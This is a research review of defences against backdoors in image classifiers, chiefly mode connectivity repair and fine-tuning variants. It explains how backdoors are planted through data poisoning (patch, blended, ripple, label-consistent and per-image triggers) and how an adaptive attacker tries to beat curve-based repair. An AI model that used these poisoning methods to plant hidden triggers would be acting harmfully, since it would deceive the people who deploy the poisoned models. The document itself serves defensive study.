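# Removing Backdoors from Neural Networks by Path-Based Fine-Tuning, and Restoring Clean Accuracy

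## Backdoors, how their removal is scored, and paths between networks

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into it. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose. Removing a backdoor from a trained network, which researchers call purification, means changing its weights (the numbers that training sets) until the trigger stops working, without harming its performance on ordinary inputs. One family of methods moves the weights along a chosen path, guided by a small set of clean examples. These methods draw on two bodies of research that developed separately. Security research on backdoors took shape around 2017, and the main results on how the many good solutions to a single training problem connect to one another date from 2018.

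### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network. The customer specifies the architecture, receives the weights, and accepts them if the network scores well enough on held-out images. The attacker has full control of the training and can, for example, add images, change labels, alter the learning rate, or even set weights by hand. The customer's check misses the backdoor because the held-out images contain no triggers. In the experiments on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the corner worked as a trigger. Across 90 versions of the attack, each making the network misread one digit as another, the error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits.

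An attacker can also plant a backdoor by altering only the training data, and most of the literature assumes this weaker attacker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as the fraction of training examples that are altered.

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the whole procedure on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Zhao and colleagues put a trigger pattern in the bottom right corner of 5,000 training images (10%) and changed their labels to one chosen class. They then trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, on the whole set. The 5,000 altered images have almost nothing in common except the trigger and the label, so the trigger is by far the easiest thing to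 learn from them. The trained network misclassified 15% of clean test images, compared with 12% for an untampered network, and assigned 99.93% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

Backdoors also work in the physical world. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector to classify stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

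Experiments on removal use the same few attacks. BadNets adds a visible patch to an image and changes its label. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced blended attacks, which mix a faint pattern into the image. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned images in a face-recognition set of about 600,000 to push the success rate above 90%.

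Both of those attacks leave mislabelled pictures in the training set, where a careful person might notice them. Two others keep every label plausible. The SIG attack, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds a weak sinusoidal ripple to pictures that already belong to the target class. Since these pictures are recognisable without the ripple, the network is less likely to rely on it, and the attacker has to poison more of them. On digits, the attack weakened quickly once fewer than 20% of the target class carried the ripple. The label-consistent attack (LC), from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019), addresses this by first making the poisoned pictures hard to classify, using adversarial perturbation or a generative model, so that the trigger becomes the easier cue.

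The last two attacks do not use a fixed trigger. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) introduced SSBA, which encodes a text string into each image as invisible noise that differs from image to image. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, Nguyen and Tran (2020) trained a generator that makes a new trigger for every input. Defences that try to reconstruct one universal trigger are poorly suited to both attacks.

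### What the defender has, and the two scores

The defender has a suspect network and a small number of clean, correctly labelled examples. The defender does not know the trigger or the target label, and may not know whether there is a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues gave their defender between 50 and 2,500 clean images, which is 0.1% to 5% as many as the 50,000 used to train the network. These are far too few to train a good replacement, so the defender tries to repair the suspect network instead.

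Two numbers describe the result of a repair. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the attacker's target label.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target label is "automobile". The suspect network classifies 900 of the clean images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90%. The tester adds the trigger to the 900 images that do not show automobiles, and the network labels 855 of them "automobile", so the attack success rate is 95%. After a repair, the network classifies 870 clean images correctly and labels 27 of the triggered ones "automobile", which gives a clean accuracy of 87% and an attack success rate of 3%. The tester leaves out the real automobiles because a correct answer on them would count as a successful attack. The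 definition by Barni and colleagues also excludes them, but the formula in the survey by Abbasi and colleagues uses the whole test set. Under that formula, a network without a backdoor that classified every image correctly would still score about 10%.

Attack success rate and clean accuracy must be considered together, because a network can do well on one and badly on the other. A network that answers "frog" to everything has an attack success rate of zero but a clean accuracy of 10%. Zhao and colleagues' baselines failed in both ways. A new network trained from scratch on 50 clean images had an attack success rate of only 2.1%, but it classified just 20% of clean images correctly. Pruning (deleting weights, here followed by fine-tuning on the same 50 images) kept clean accuracy at 81%, but the attack still worked 82% of the time.

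A third baseline, adding random noise to the backdoored network's weights, is harder to interpret. It cut clean accuracy to 21% and left attack success at 97%. The backdoor may have survived damage that destroyed nearly everything else, or the network may label almost every picture an automobile, with or without the trigger, which would produce similar numbers. Once clean accuracy has collapsed, neither a high nor a low attack success rate shows whether the backdoor remains.

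Even a network without a backdoor has an attack success rate slightly above zero. If it has a 12% error rate and its errors fall evenly on the nine wrong labels, it will assign about 1.3% of images to the target label. A repaired network with an attack success rate of 1% or 2% is therefore about as good on this measure as one that never had a backdoor. Neither score measures post-purification robustness, which is whether the attack success rate stays low when someone tries to restore the backdoor.

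Scores from different papers are seldom directly comparable because the poisoning rate, architecture and supply of clean data vary. *BackdoorBench* (2024) attempts to fix this by running attacks against defences under common conditions, with five poisoning rates, four models and four datasets, for 11,492 pairings in all.

### The loss landscape

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are on some set of data, and training lowers it step by step. Once the architecture and the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. A ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 270,000 weights, so each setting of its weights is a point in a space with that many dimensions. If the loss at each point is treated as a height, the heights form a surface called the loss landscape. A basin is a connected region where the loss is low.

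A defender has only clean data from which to compute a loss. A backdoored network has a low loss on these data, as a network without a backdoor does. Because the data contain no triggered images, the loss is largely unaffected by whether the backdoor is present. If the region of weights with low clean loss is large enough to move through, the defender might be able to reach a network that keeps its clean accuracy but is unaffected by the trigger.

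The simplest way to travel is in a straight line. Take two networks of the same architecture with weights w₁ and w₂, and mix them weight by weight in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, with λ running from 0 to 1. The barrier is the amount by which the loss rises along the way. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, gives the usual formula:

B(w₁, w₂) = max over λ in [0, 1] of L((1 − λ)w₁ + λw₂) − ½ (L(w₁) + L(w₂))

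The first term is the loss of the worst mixture on the line, and the second is the average loss of the two ends. Researchers often use the error rate instead of the loss. If both ends misclassify 7% of test images and the worst mixture misclassifies 90%, the barrier is 83 percentage points. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly connected.

Networks trained separately from different random starting weights usually fall far short of this. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and tested the mixtures between them. For VGG-16, the error reached 90% in the middle of the line, the same as random guessing among ten classes. For two residual networks, a more recent design, the worst errors were 80% and 66%. Judging by these results, each solution seems to lie at the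 bottom of its own isolated valley, which was the common view for years.

### Curves between networks

The picture was an artefact of looking only along straight lines. Garipov and colleagues found that a path with a single bend could join the same pairs of networks with almost constant loss and accuracy. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) found the same thing independently in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, using a method from molecular physics. They placed a chain of intermediate networks between two trained ones, moved each at right angles to the chain to lower its loss, and added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still too high. For residual and densely connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training loss stayed essentially level along the resulting paths, and test error rose slightly. Draxler and colleagues concluded that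 the good solutions form something closer to one connected region than to a set of separate valleys. This finding is called mode connectivity, where a mode is a well-trained set of weights.

The purification methods mostly inherit Garipov and colleagues' version, because it is easy to train. Their smooth path is a quadratic Bézier curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, for t between 0 and 1

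The formula gives w₁ at t = 0 and w₂ at t = 1. Training keeps these ends fixed and changes only θ, a third full set of weights that pulls the curve to one side. The curve does not normally pass through θ. At t = 0.5, the network on the curve is a quarter w₁, half θ and a quarter w₂. If θ is exactly halfway between the two ends, the formula reduces to the straight line (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂. Training θ bends this line until it goes around the barrier.

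Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw t at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.
2. Compute the weights φ(t) and load them into the network.
3. Measure the loss of that network on a batch of data.
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.

Repeating this many times minimises the average loss over t. By the chain rule, the gradient for θ is the ordinary gradient at φ(t) multiplied by 2t(1 − t). That factor is 0.5 in the middle of the curve and falls to zero at the ends, so draws near the middle contribute most to the updates of θ. Garipov and colleagues would have preferred to average over the length of the curve, so that stretches where the weights change quickly count for more, but the gradient of that average is intractable for a Bézier curve. They measured both averages on the finished curves and found them very close.

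The position t says how much of each ingredient a network on the curve contains:

| t | share of w₁ | share of θ | share of w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

At t = 0.1, the coefficients are 0.9² = 0.81 for w₁, 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for θ and 0.1² = 0.01 for the other endpoint. The network is still mostly w₁, and almost all of the change comes from θ. By t = 0.4, θ has the largest coefficient.

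These shares are not shares of behaviour. Garipov and colleagues took a curve between two ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100 and averaged the predictions of the network at t = 0 with those of networks further along. Averaging helps only when two networks make different mistakes. It began to help at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onward it helped as much as averaging the two independently trained endpoints. So the networks on the curve have similar accuracy but compute noticeably different functions, including some networks quite close to the starting point. A defender would want this property, but the experiment does not show that a backdoor is among the things that change, since these networks had no planted backdoor.

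The low-loss curve between two networks is not unique. In two training runs, the same pair of VGG-16 networks was connected by a path made of two straight segments. The bends in the two paths were 29.6 units apart, and the networks were 50 apart, so the low-loss region evidently has room for quite different paths.

### When a straight line is enough

Some pairs of networks can be connected by a straight line instead of a curve, and these pairs usually share the early part of their training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end with different random data orders and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the copies, and counted a rise of less than 2% as no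 barrier.

Copies that separated at the very start had a barrier between them as high as random guessing, even though their initial weights were identical. The one exception was a small network for handwritten digits. Copies that separated a little later were linearly connected. On CIFAR-10, this took 1.5% of training for VGG-16 and 3% for ResNet-20. ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger task, needed 20%. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart. To test whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues gave every copy of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run after the split, and the results did not change.

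Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested how small a difference is enough to create a barrier between two copies of a network. They trained both copies on the same data in the same order and changed the weights of one copy once. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier. Half a percent of the way through, the same changes had much less effect, and past the halfway point only very large changes produced any barrier.

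Fine-tuning (further training of a trained network) starts from the stable end of this range. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. A defender who lightly fine-tunes a suspect image classifier should therefore expect it to stay in the same basin as the backdoored network, with low clean loss along the straight line between the two. This is some reason to doubt that light fine-tuning moves a network far from its backdoor, but low clean loss doesn't show how networks along the line classify triggered images.

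Language models are less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, a text model, that had been pre-trained for 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pre-trained version had the largest barriers. OLMo, a text-generating model, also became less stable with more pre-training when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. They speculate that long pre-training overfits a model and leaves it brittle. Two copies fine-tuned from the same language model may therefore not be linearly connected, and the barrier between them has to be measured to find out.

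Networks with no shared training generally need the curve. The known exception relies on permutation symmetry. Reordering a network's neurons leaves its output unchanged, and a suitable reordering can align two separately trained networks. However, *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still found large barriers after reordering in ResNet-20 networks of ordinary width.

It is still partly unclear how widely these curves exist, because most of the evidence comes from image classifiers on small datasets. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found low-loss paths for two other kinds of model: a diffusion model, which generates pictures from noise, and a small model that matches images to captions. Moving all the layers at once failed, so they shifted the weights a few layers at a time and retrained after every move to bring the loss back down. This takes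 much more work than training a single θ. They report one pair of networks for each kind of model, and several layers did not reach their target exactly.

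## Mode connectivity repair: training a curve between two networks

Zhao and colleagues were the first to use these curves against backdoors. They considered a user who has two networks from untrusted sources and a small number of clean images. Both networks respond to the trigger. A curve trained between them on the clean images should pass through networks that classify clean images well, and the training does not reward responding to the trigger. In their experiments, most networks on the curve did not respond to it. They called the method path connection, and later papers call it mode connectivity repair.

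### The procedure

The defender starts with two networks of the same architecture, w₁ and w₂, and a small set of clean, labelled images. The repair then has four steps:

1. Fix w₁ and w₂ as the two ends of a quadratic Bézier curve.
2. Train the middle point θ as described earlier, using only the clean images and the cross-entropy loss (the usual loss for classifiers). Zhao and colleagues trained for 100 epochs, meaning 100 passes through the clean set.
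3. Choose a position on the finished curve, usually near one end.
4. Compute the weights at that position and keep that network.

Training for 100 epochs on 2,500 images takes 250,000 image presentations, as many as five epochs on the full CIFAR-10 training set. This is little compute if the defender already has a second network.

The position on the curve matters because the backdoor is intact at both ends, while clean accuracy is usually worst around the middle. Zhao and colleagues trained ten curves between a pair of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and reported the average results at four positions. With 2,500 clean images, clean accuracy was 87% at the best position and 79% at the worst. With 50 images, it was 69% at the best and 37% at the worst.

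A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, so they must choose t from clean accuracy alone. If a full test set is available, Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing a network whose clean accuracy is 6 percentage points below that of the end network. A defender with only the small clean set should allow a drop of 10 points, and estimate accuracy by holding out a different fifth of the images each time and training the curve on the rest. The rule uses lost accuracy as a rough sign that the network has moved far enough from the backdoor. It is more cautious than the choices behind the main results. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 images, the network they reported, at t = 0.1, was slightly more accurate than either end network, so a defender following the rule would have moved further along the curve and lost some of that accuracy.

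### The 2020 results

Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a 26-layer ResNet on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. They trained both networks in each pair on the same poisoned data, with a white patch as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%. The attack succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images in all four networks. They took the clean images for the repair from the standard test set and used a separate 5,000 test images for scoring.

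The table compares the curve, at t = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and t = 0.2 on SVHN, with three alternatives that used the same clean images. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2,500 images | CIFAR-10, 50 images | SVHN, 2,500 images | SVHN, 250 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 88% / 1.1% | 63% / 2.5% | 96% / 2.5% | 89% / 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 84% / 1.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 96% / 14% | 89% / 63% |
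| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 88% / 43% | 81% / 82% | 96% / 80% | 91% / 92% |
| Training from scratch | 50% / 0.4% | 20% / 2.1% | 87% / 3% | 34% / 2.2% |

The curve beat fine-tuning on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the two methods removed the backdoor equally well, but the curve's clean accuracy was 4 points higher with 2,500 images and 17 points higher with 50. On SVHN with 250 images, the two methods had the same clean accuracy, but the attack still worked 63% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 4.3% for the curve. The curve was less effective with only 50 SVHN images, where the attack worked 16% of the time.

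Pruning kept the most clean accuracy but weakened the backdoor least. Zhao and colleagues deleted about 60% of the VGG network's parameters and 20% of the ResNet's, choosing filters with little effect on accuracy, and then fine-tuned what remained. A filter's effect on clean accuracy is evidently a poor guide to its role in the backdoor. Training from scratch avoided the backdoor but came near a usable accuracy only on SVHN with 2,500 images. Random noise did badly on both measures here too, leaving one SVHN network with 13% clean accuracy and 51% attack success.

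When Zhao and colleagues swapped the architectures, the curve's advantage in clean accuracy mostly disappeared. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning kept more clean accuracy than the curve at every data size except 2,500 images. With 250 images, fine-tuning kept 83% and the curve kept 77%, but fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 20%, compared with 2.3% for the curve.

Fine-tuning's results also depend on its learning rate, the size of each training step. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, a rate of 0.01 kept more clean accuracy than the curve but left attack success at about 40%. A rate of 0.05 reduced attack success faster but lost more accuracy. Defenders can't measure attack success, so they can't tell which rate is right. The curve was less sensitive to the learning rate. Across the ten runs mentioned above, which used different starting points and learning rates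 from 0.005 to 0.02, the standard deviation at the best position with 2,500 images was about 0.2 points for clean accuracy and 0.5 points for attack success. This consistency is a better argument for the method than the 4-point gap on CIFAR-10, which a different learning rate might have narrowed.

A network could also have a low attack success rate but still give triggered images some other wrong label. Zhao and colleagues checked this by scoring triggered images against their true labels. Away from the ends of the curve, the error rate on these images followed the error rate on clean ones, so the repaired networks mostly labelled triggered images correctly. The repair also worked on CIFAR-100, and on a pair of networks with different poisoning rates (30% and 10%).

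### Repairing a single network

Most users have only one suspect network, so Zhao and colleagues proposed making the second endpoint by fine-tuning a copy of that network on clean images, then training the curve between the original and the copy. On CIFAR-10, they fine-tuned the copy on 2,000 images for 100 epochs, after which the trigger had no effect on it. They then trained curves with various amounts of clean data. On the curve trained with 250 images, the attack failed on every triggered image by t = 0.25, a quarter of the way from the backdoored end.

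This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the fine-tuned copy at the other end was already free of the backdoor and, as Zhao and colleagues note, more accurate than the network at t = 0.25. A defender in that position should keep the copy. The comparison is a little unfair to the curve, which had 250 images while the copy had 2,000, but it leaves open whether the curve adds anything to the earlier fine-tuning. The curve would be most useful when fine-tuning alone fails to remove the backdoor, a case this experiment did not cover.

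Even so, other researchers usually tested the single-network version. *DECK* (2022), for instance, describes the method's two endpoints as the poisoned model and its fine-tuned version.

### Why the backdoor disappears

Training on clean images does not directly penalize a backdoor, so Zhao and colleagues offered two analyses of why the networks on the curve lose it.

Zhao and colleagues first asked whether any sufficiently large change to the weights would repair a backdoored network. They made 1,000 copies of a backdoored network and added random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation equal to the difference between the two endpoints at that weight. The copies had low clean accuracy and high attack success, and they concluded that random changes are very unlikely to produce a good network.

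The conclusion is surely right, but the noise was much larger than the move it stands in for. The Bézier formula can be rearranged as

φ(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + tw₂ + 2t(1 − t)(θ − ½(w₁ + w₂))

At t = 0.1, the network has moved a tenth of the way from w₁ to w₂, plus 0.18 times the displacement of θ from the midpoint between them. The noise moves a network by roughly the whole distance between w₁ and w₂. To move the network at t = 0.1 that far, θ would have to lie about five times that distance from the midpoint. A fairer test would have used noise of the same size as the actual move, but even that would show only that a trained direction is better than a random one. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in a trained direction, and on CIFAR-10 with the VGG network it removed the backdoor as well as the curve did. Much of the 2020 result may therefore come from training on clean images, whether or not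 the training uses a curve. The SVHN result is the best evidence that the curve contributes something more.

The second analysis compares input gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each pixel of an image changed slightly, and so show which parts of the image the network is sensitive to. For each image, Zhao and colleagues took the cosine similarity s between the input gradient of a network on the curve and that of an endpoint, and converted it into a distance, m = |s − 1|/2. The distance is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 0.5 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The distance from the nearer endpoint was consistently smaller for clean images than for triggered ones, so the networks on the curve respond to clean images much as the endpoints do, but respond differently to triggered images.

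This describes the repair in more detail but doesn't explain its cause. If a network stops giving the attacker's label to triggered images, its gradients on those images should change. The argument linking gradients to behaviour also assumes that the loss on each image is constant along the curve. That is roughly true for clean images, because the training is designed to make it so, but it can't be true for triggered images, whose predicted labels change along the curve. Neither analysis predicts which backdoors the method will remove.

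### An attacker who knows about the curve

Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects this defence. The attacker trains two backdoored networks on CIFAR-10, then trains a curve between them on poisoned data, adjusting the two ends along with θ. The attack fails less than 5% of the time on every network along this curve. The attacker releases only the two end networks, and the defender trains a new curve between them on clean images that the attacker cannot tamper with.

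The new curve still removed the backdoor over most of its length. At t = 0.27, clean accuracy was 90% and attack success 3.8% with 2,500 clean images, compared with 75% and 5.6% with 50. The attacker controls the curve's endpoints, but the defender controls θ, and many low-loss curves connect the same two networks.

The attack did narrow the part of the curve that resisted the trigger, from nearly everything between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 in the main experiments to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. A defender who had chosen t = 0.1 would probably have kept a backdoored network. Fine-tuning withstood the attack about as well as the curve did, with 88% clean accuracy and 4.1% attack success at 2,500 images, so the result may be due more to the weakness of this attack than to the strength of curves.

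An attacker who supplies both networks also has the simpler option of making them almost identical. Zhao and colleagues recognised this and advised falling back on the single-network version, so the defence against such an attacker is only as good as that version.

### Later tests

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, tested the single-network method against six attacks, using a small WideResNet and 5% of the clean training data. They first used the same backdoored network as both endpoints. The curve then degenerates. With w₁ = w₂, the formula becomes

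φ(t) = (1 − 2t(1 − t))w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ

This path is a straight line from w₁ halfway to θ and back. At t = 0.3, which Li and colleagues used, the network is 58% w₁ and 42% θ. The path uses no second solution, and training θ is an unusual form of fine-tuning.

Even so, this version reduced attack success to 4.7% for the BadNets patch and 1.6% for the SIG ripple. It did much less against a blended random pattern, which still worked 64% of the time. Replacing one endpoint with a fine-tuned copy, as Zhao and colleagues had proposed, made all six attacks more successful, with the patch working 6% of the time and the blended pattern 71%. Ordinary fine-tuning did better against the blended pattern, reducing its success to 37%, but did worse on average over the six attacks (37% against 26% for the degenerate curve). With more data, 20% of the training set, the curve stopped nearly all the attacks.

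The two-network version can also fail. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran) describes the method as joining two tampered networks and tests it on CIFAR-10 against the paper's own attack, which makes a new trigger for each image. All along the curve, the attack failed about as often as the network misclassified clean images. The two rates differed by at most 20 percentage points, at t = 0.5 with 2,500 images. So at any point on the curve with a 10% clean error rate, the attack would still have worked at least 70% of the time.

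*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (2022) reports a similar failure for networks that follow an object through a video. The experimenters trained a second backdoored tracker from a different random start and used the network at the middle of the curve between the two. Precision on triggered videos, which a successful repair would have raised, fell from 25.5% to 17.3% with 5% clean data and to 22.1% with 10%.

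The broadest retest is by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*. They used the single-network version at t = 0.4, trained the curve for 200 epochs on 5% of the clean training data, and counted a repair as successful if attack success fell below 15%. The table shows attack success before and after the repair for some of the attacks they tested.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoning rate | Before | After |
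|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 10% | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patch | 1% | 74.7% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 10% | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 5% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ImageNet100, BadNets patch | 1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet100, Blended | 1% | 98.0% | 97.6% |

The first row is the attack closest to the one Zhao and colleagues used, and the single-network version worked against it. Changing only the trigger, from a patch to a faint picture spread over the whole image, raised the attack success rate after repair from 2% to 98%. The poisoning rate also matters, at least for the patch. At 1% poisoning, the repair on CIFAR-10 narrowly missed the 15% mark. On ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the repair had no effect even on the patch attack. Results also varied with architecture. With 5% poisoning,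 the patch still worked 55% of the time after repair on a VGG network, compared with 7.6% on the ResNet.

Clean accuracy hardly changed when the repair failed. In the Blended case at 5% poisoning, it went from 93.7% to 93.2%, so a defender who could see only clean accuracy would not have known that the repair had barely weakened the attack. Pruning 1% of the network and fine-tuning it for 100 epochs weakened the attack more, but the attack still succeeded 49% of the time. Peng and colleagues attribute the failures to the fine-tuned endpoint lying in the same basin as the backdoored network.

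Two of the successes on CIFAR-10 may have a separate explanation. The repair cut the success rate of SIG from 97.4% to 1.3% and of the label-consistent attack from 99.7% to 12.8%, but only at 10% poisoning. At 5%, both attacks still worked more than 95% of the time after the repair. Both alter only pictures of the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so 10% poisoning affects every training picture of that class. The networks backdoored at this rate had a clean accuracy of only about 84%, roughly nine points below the others, presumably because they had trouble recognising the target class without the trigger. In that situation, the networks make errors on clean images that are tied to the backdoor, and training on clean images corrects those errors.

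The 2025 results therefore don't contradict the 2020 ones, because the two set-ups differ in several ways at once:

| | 2020 main experiments | 2025 retest |
|---|---|---|
| Second endpoint | separately trained backdoored network | slightly fine-tuned copy |
| Network on CIFAR-10 | VGG | mainly an 18-layer ResNet |
| Triggers | white patch | patches, overlays, ripples, per-image noise and others |
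| Poisoning rate | 10% | 0.5% to 10% |
| Clean images on CIFAR-10 | 50 to 2,500, from the test set | 2,500, from the training set |
| Position on the curve | t = 0.1 | t = 0.4 |

The source of the clean images may matter. The networks in the 2020 experiments had never seen the images used for repair and would have misclassified about one in seven of them, so training had many errors to correct. A network that has already fitted its clean training images starts with a low loss on them, so training on them again may barely change its weights. Peng and colleagues did not test the two-network version, so their results do not show whether a separately trained second endpoint would have removed the Blended backdoor.

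## Fine-tuning that moves the weights away from the backdoored model

Peng and colleagues attributed the failures of single-network repair to the fine-tuned endpoint staying in the backdoored network's basin. If they are right, a defender could skip the curve and instead add a term to fine-tuning that pushes the weights away from where they started. Feature shift tuning and distance-driven detoxification both do this and need little more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

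### Why plain fine-tuning stalls

Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tracked a backdoor while fine-tuning moved the weights. They took 18-layer ResNets with four different backdoors and fine-tuned them on all the clean images they had, so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. Then they drew a straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned ones and beyond:

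θ(t) = θ_init + t(θ_ft − θ_init), for t between 0 and 2

The fine-tuned network is at t = 1, and the network at t = 2 has moved twice as far in the same direction. The clean loss and the backdoor loss were measured at each point. The backdoor loss compares the network's output on triggered images with the attacker's label, so it is low when the attack works.

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily. The backdoor loss stayed flat for SSBA, the input-aware attack and WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. Only the BadNets patch backdoor weakened. Past t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights towards networks without a working backdoor but stopped before reaching them. Wei and colleagues call the area around the starting weights where the backdoor loss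 stays low the "backdoor region".

Fine-tuning does not always stop where the backdoor loss is low. In the same paper's main experiments, which used a clean set 5% the size of the training set, it cut the success rate of the input-aware attack to 1.7% and that of WaNet to 17%, though SSBA still worked 75% of the time. A network with a 1.7% attack success rate cannot have a low backdoor loss, so the training settings presumably differed between the two experiments.

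Fine-tuning stalls because it follows the gradient of the clean loss, which is computed only on clean images. If a neuron is active only when the trigger is present, its output on clean images is zero. Changing its weights slightly does not change the loss, so the gradient for those weights is zero. Real backdoors are less separate from the ordinary task because they share neurons with it.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, put this in geometric terms. Let θ_b be the weights once the network has learned the backdoor. For a triggered image x, the output after further training is approximately

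f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ − θ_b)

If clean training moves the weights at right angles to the gradient ∇f(x, θ_b), the second term is zero and the output on the triggered image stays the same. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data for 10 epochs, then on clean data alone for 100. Clean accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, and the BadNets attack still worked about 100% of the time. The angle between the clean and backdoor gradients was about 73°, which they treat as orthogonal. The cosine of 73° is 0.29, however, so the conclusion that clean training leaves the backdoor untouched is only approximate.

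*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. For clean data, the model at that point has no backdoor. Neural networks instead have large connected regions of low clean loss, and training can settle anywhere in them.

The problem also occurs in document retrieval. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a retrieval model on 27,500 clean examples left the gap in answer quality between clean and triggered questions almost unchanged.

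### Feature shift tuning

Whether plain fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on how many images the attacker poisoned. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested plain fine-tuning and linear probing, which retrains only the last layer, on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They chose learning rates that kept clean accuracy near 92%. At poisoning rates of 10% and above, both methods removed the BadNets, Blended and SSBA backdoors, and linear probing brought every attack's success rate below 5%. At poisoning rates of 5% and below, both methods failed except where the attack was already weak.

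The success at a 10% poisoning rate is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' results, in which plain fine-tuning left the Blended attack working 96% of the time at the same rate. Min and colleagues kept their clean images out of the poisoned training set, so the network had not already fitted them. This may explain the difference, and so may the learning rates.

To explain the failure at low poisoning rates, Min and colleagues looked at the features, the list of numbers that the network computes from an image and passes to its last layer. That layer is a linear classifier, which multiplies the features by a weight matrix w to get a score for each class. In two-dimensional plots of the features for the Blended attack, triggered images formed their own cluster at 10% poisoning but were mixed in with real images of the target class at 1%. A linear classifier can exclude a separate cluster.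 But if triggered images have nearly the same features as real images of the target class, any classifier that labels the real ones correctly will also give the triggered ones the target label, so removing the backdoor requires changing the features.

Such plots can mislead because they flatten hundreds of dimensions into two. Min and colleagues had better evidence from two simple variants of fine-tuning, both of which start by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones. FT-init then trains the whole network, while FE-tuning freezes the random layer and trains only the features, which must adapt to it. The table gives averages over BadNets, Blended, SSBA and the label-consistent attack at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. The last row shows the method they developed from these trials.

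| Method | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Linear probing | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| FT-init | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| FE-tuning | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Feature shift tuning | 93.3% | 0.4% |

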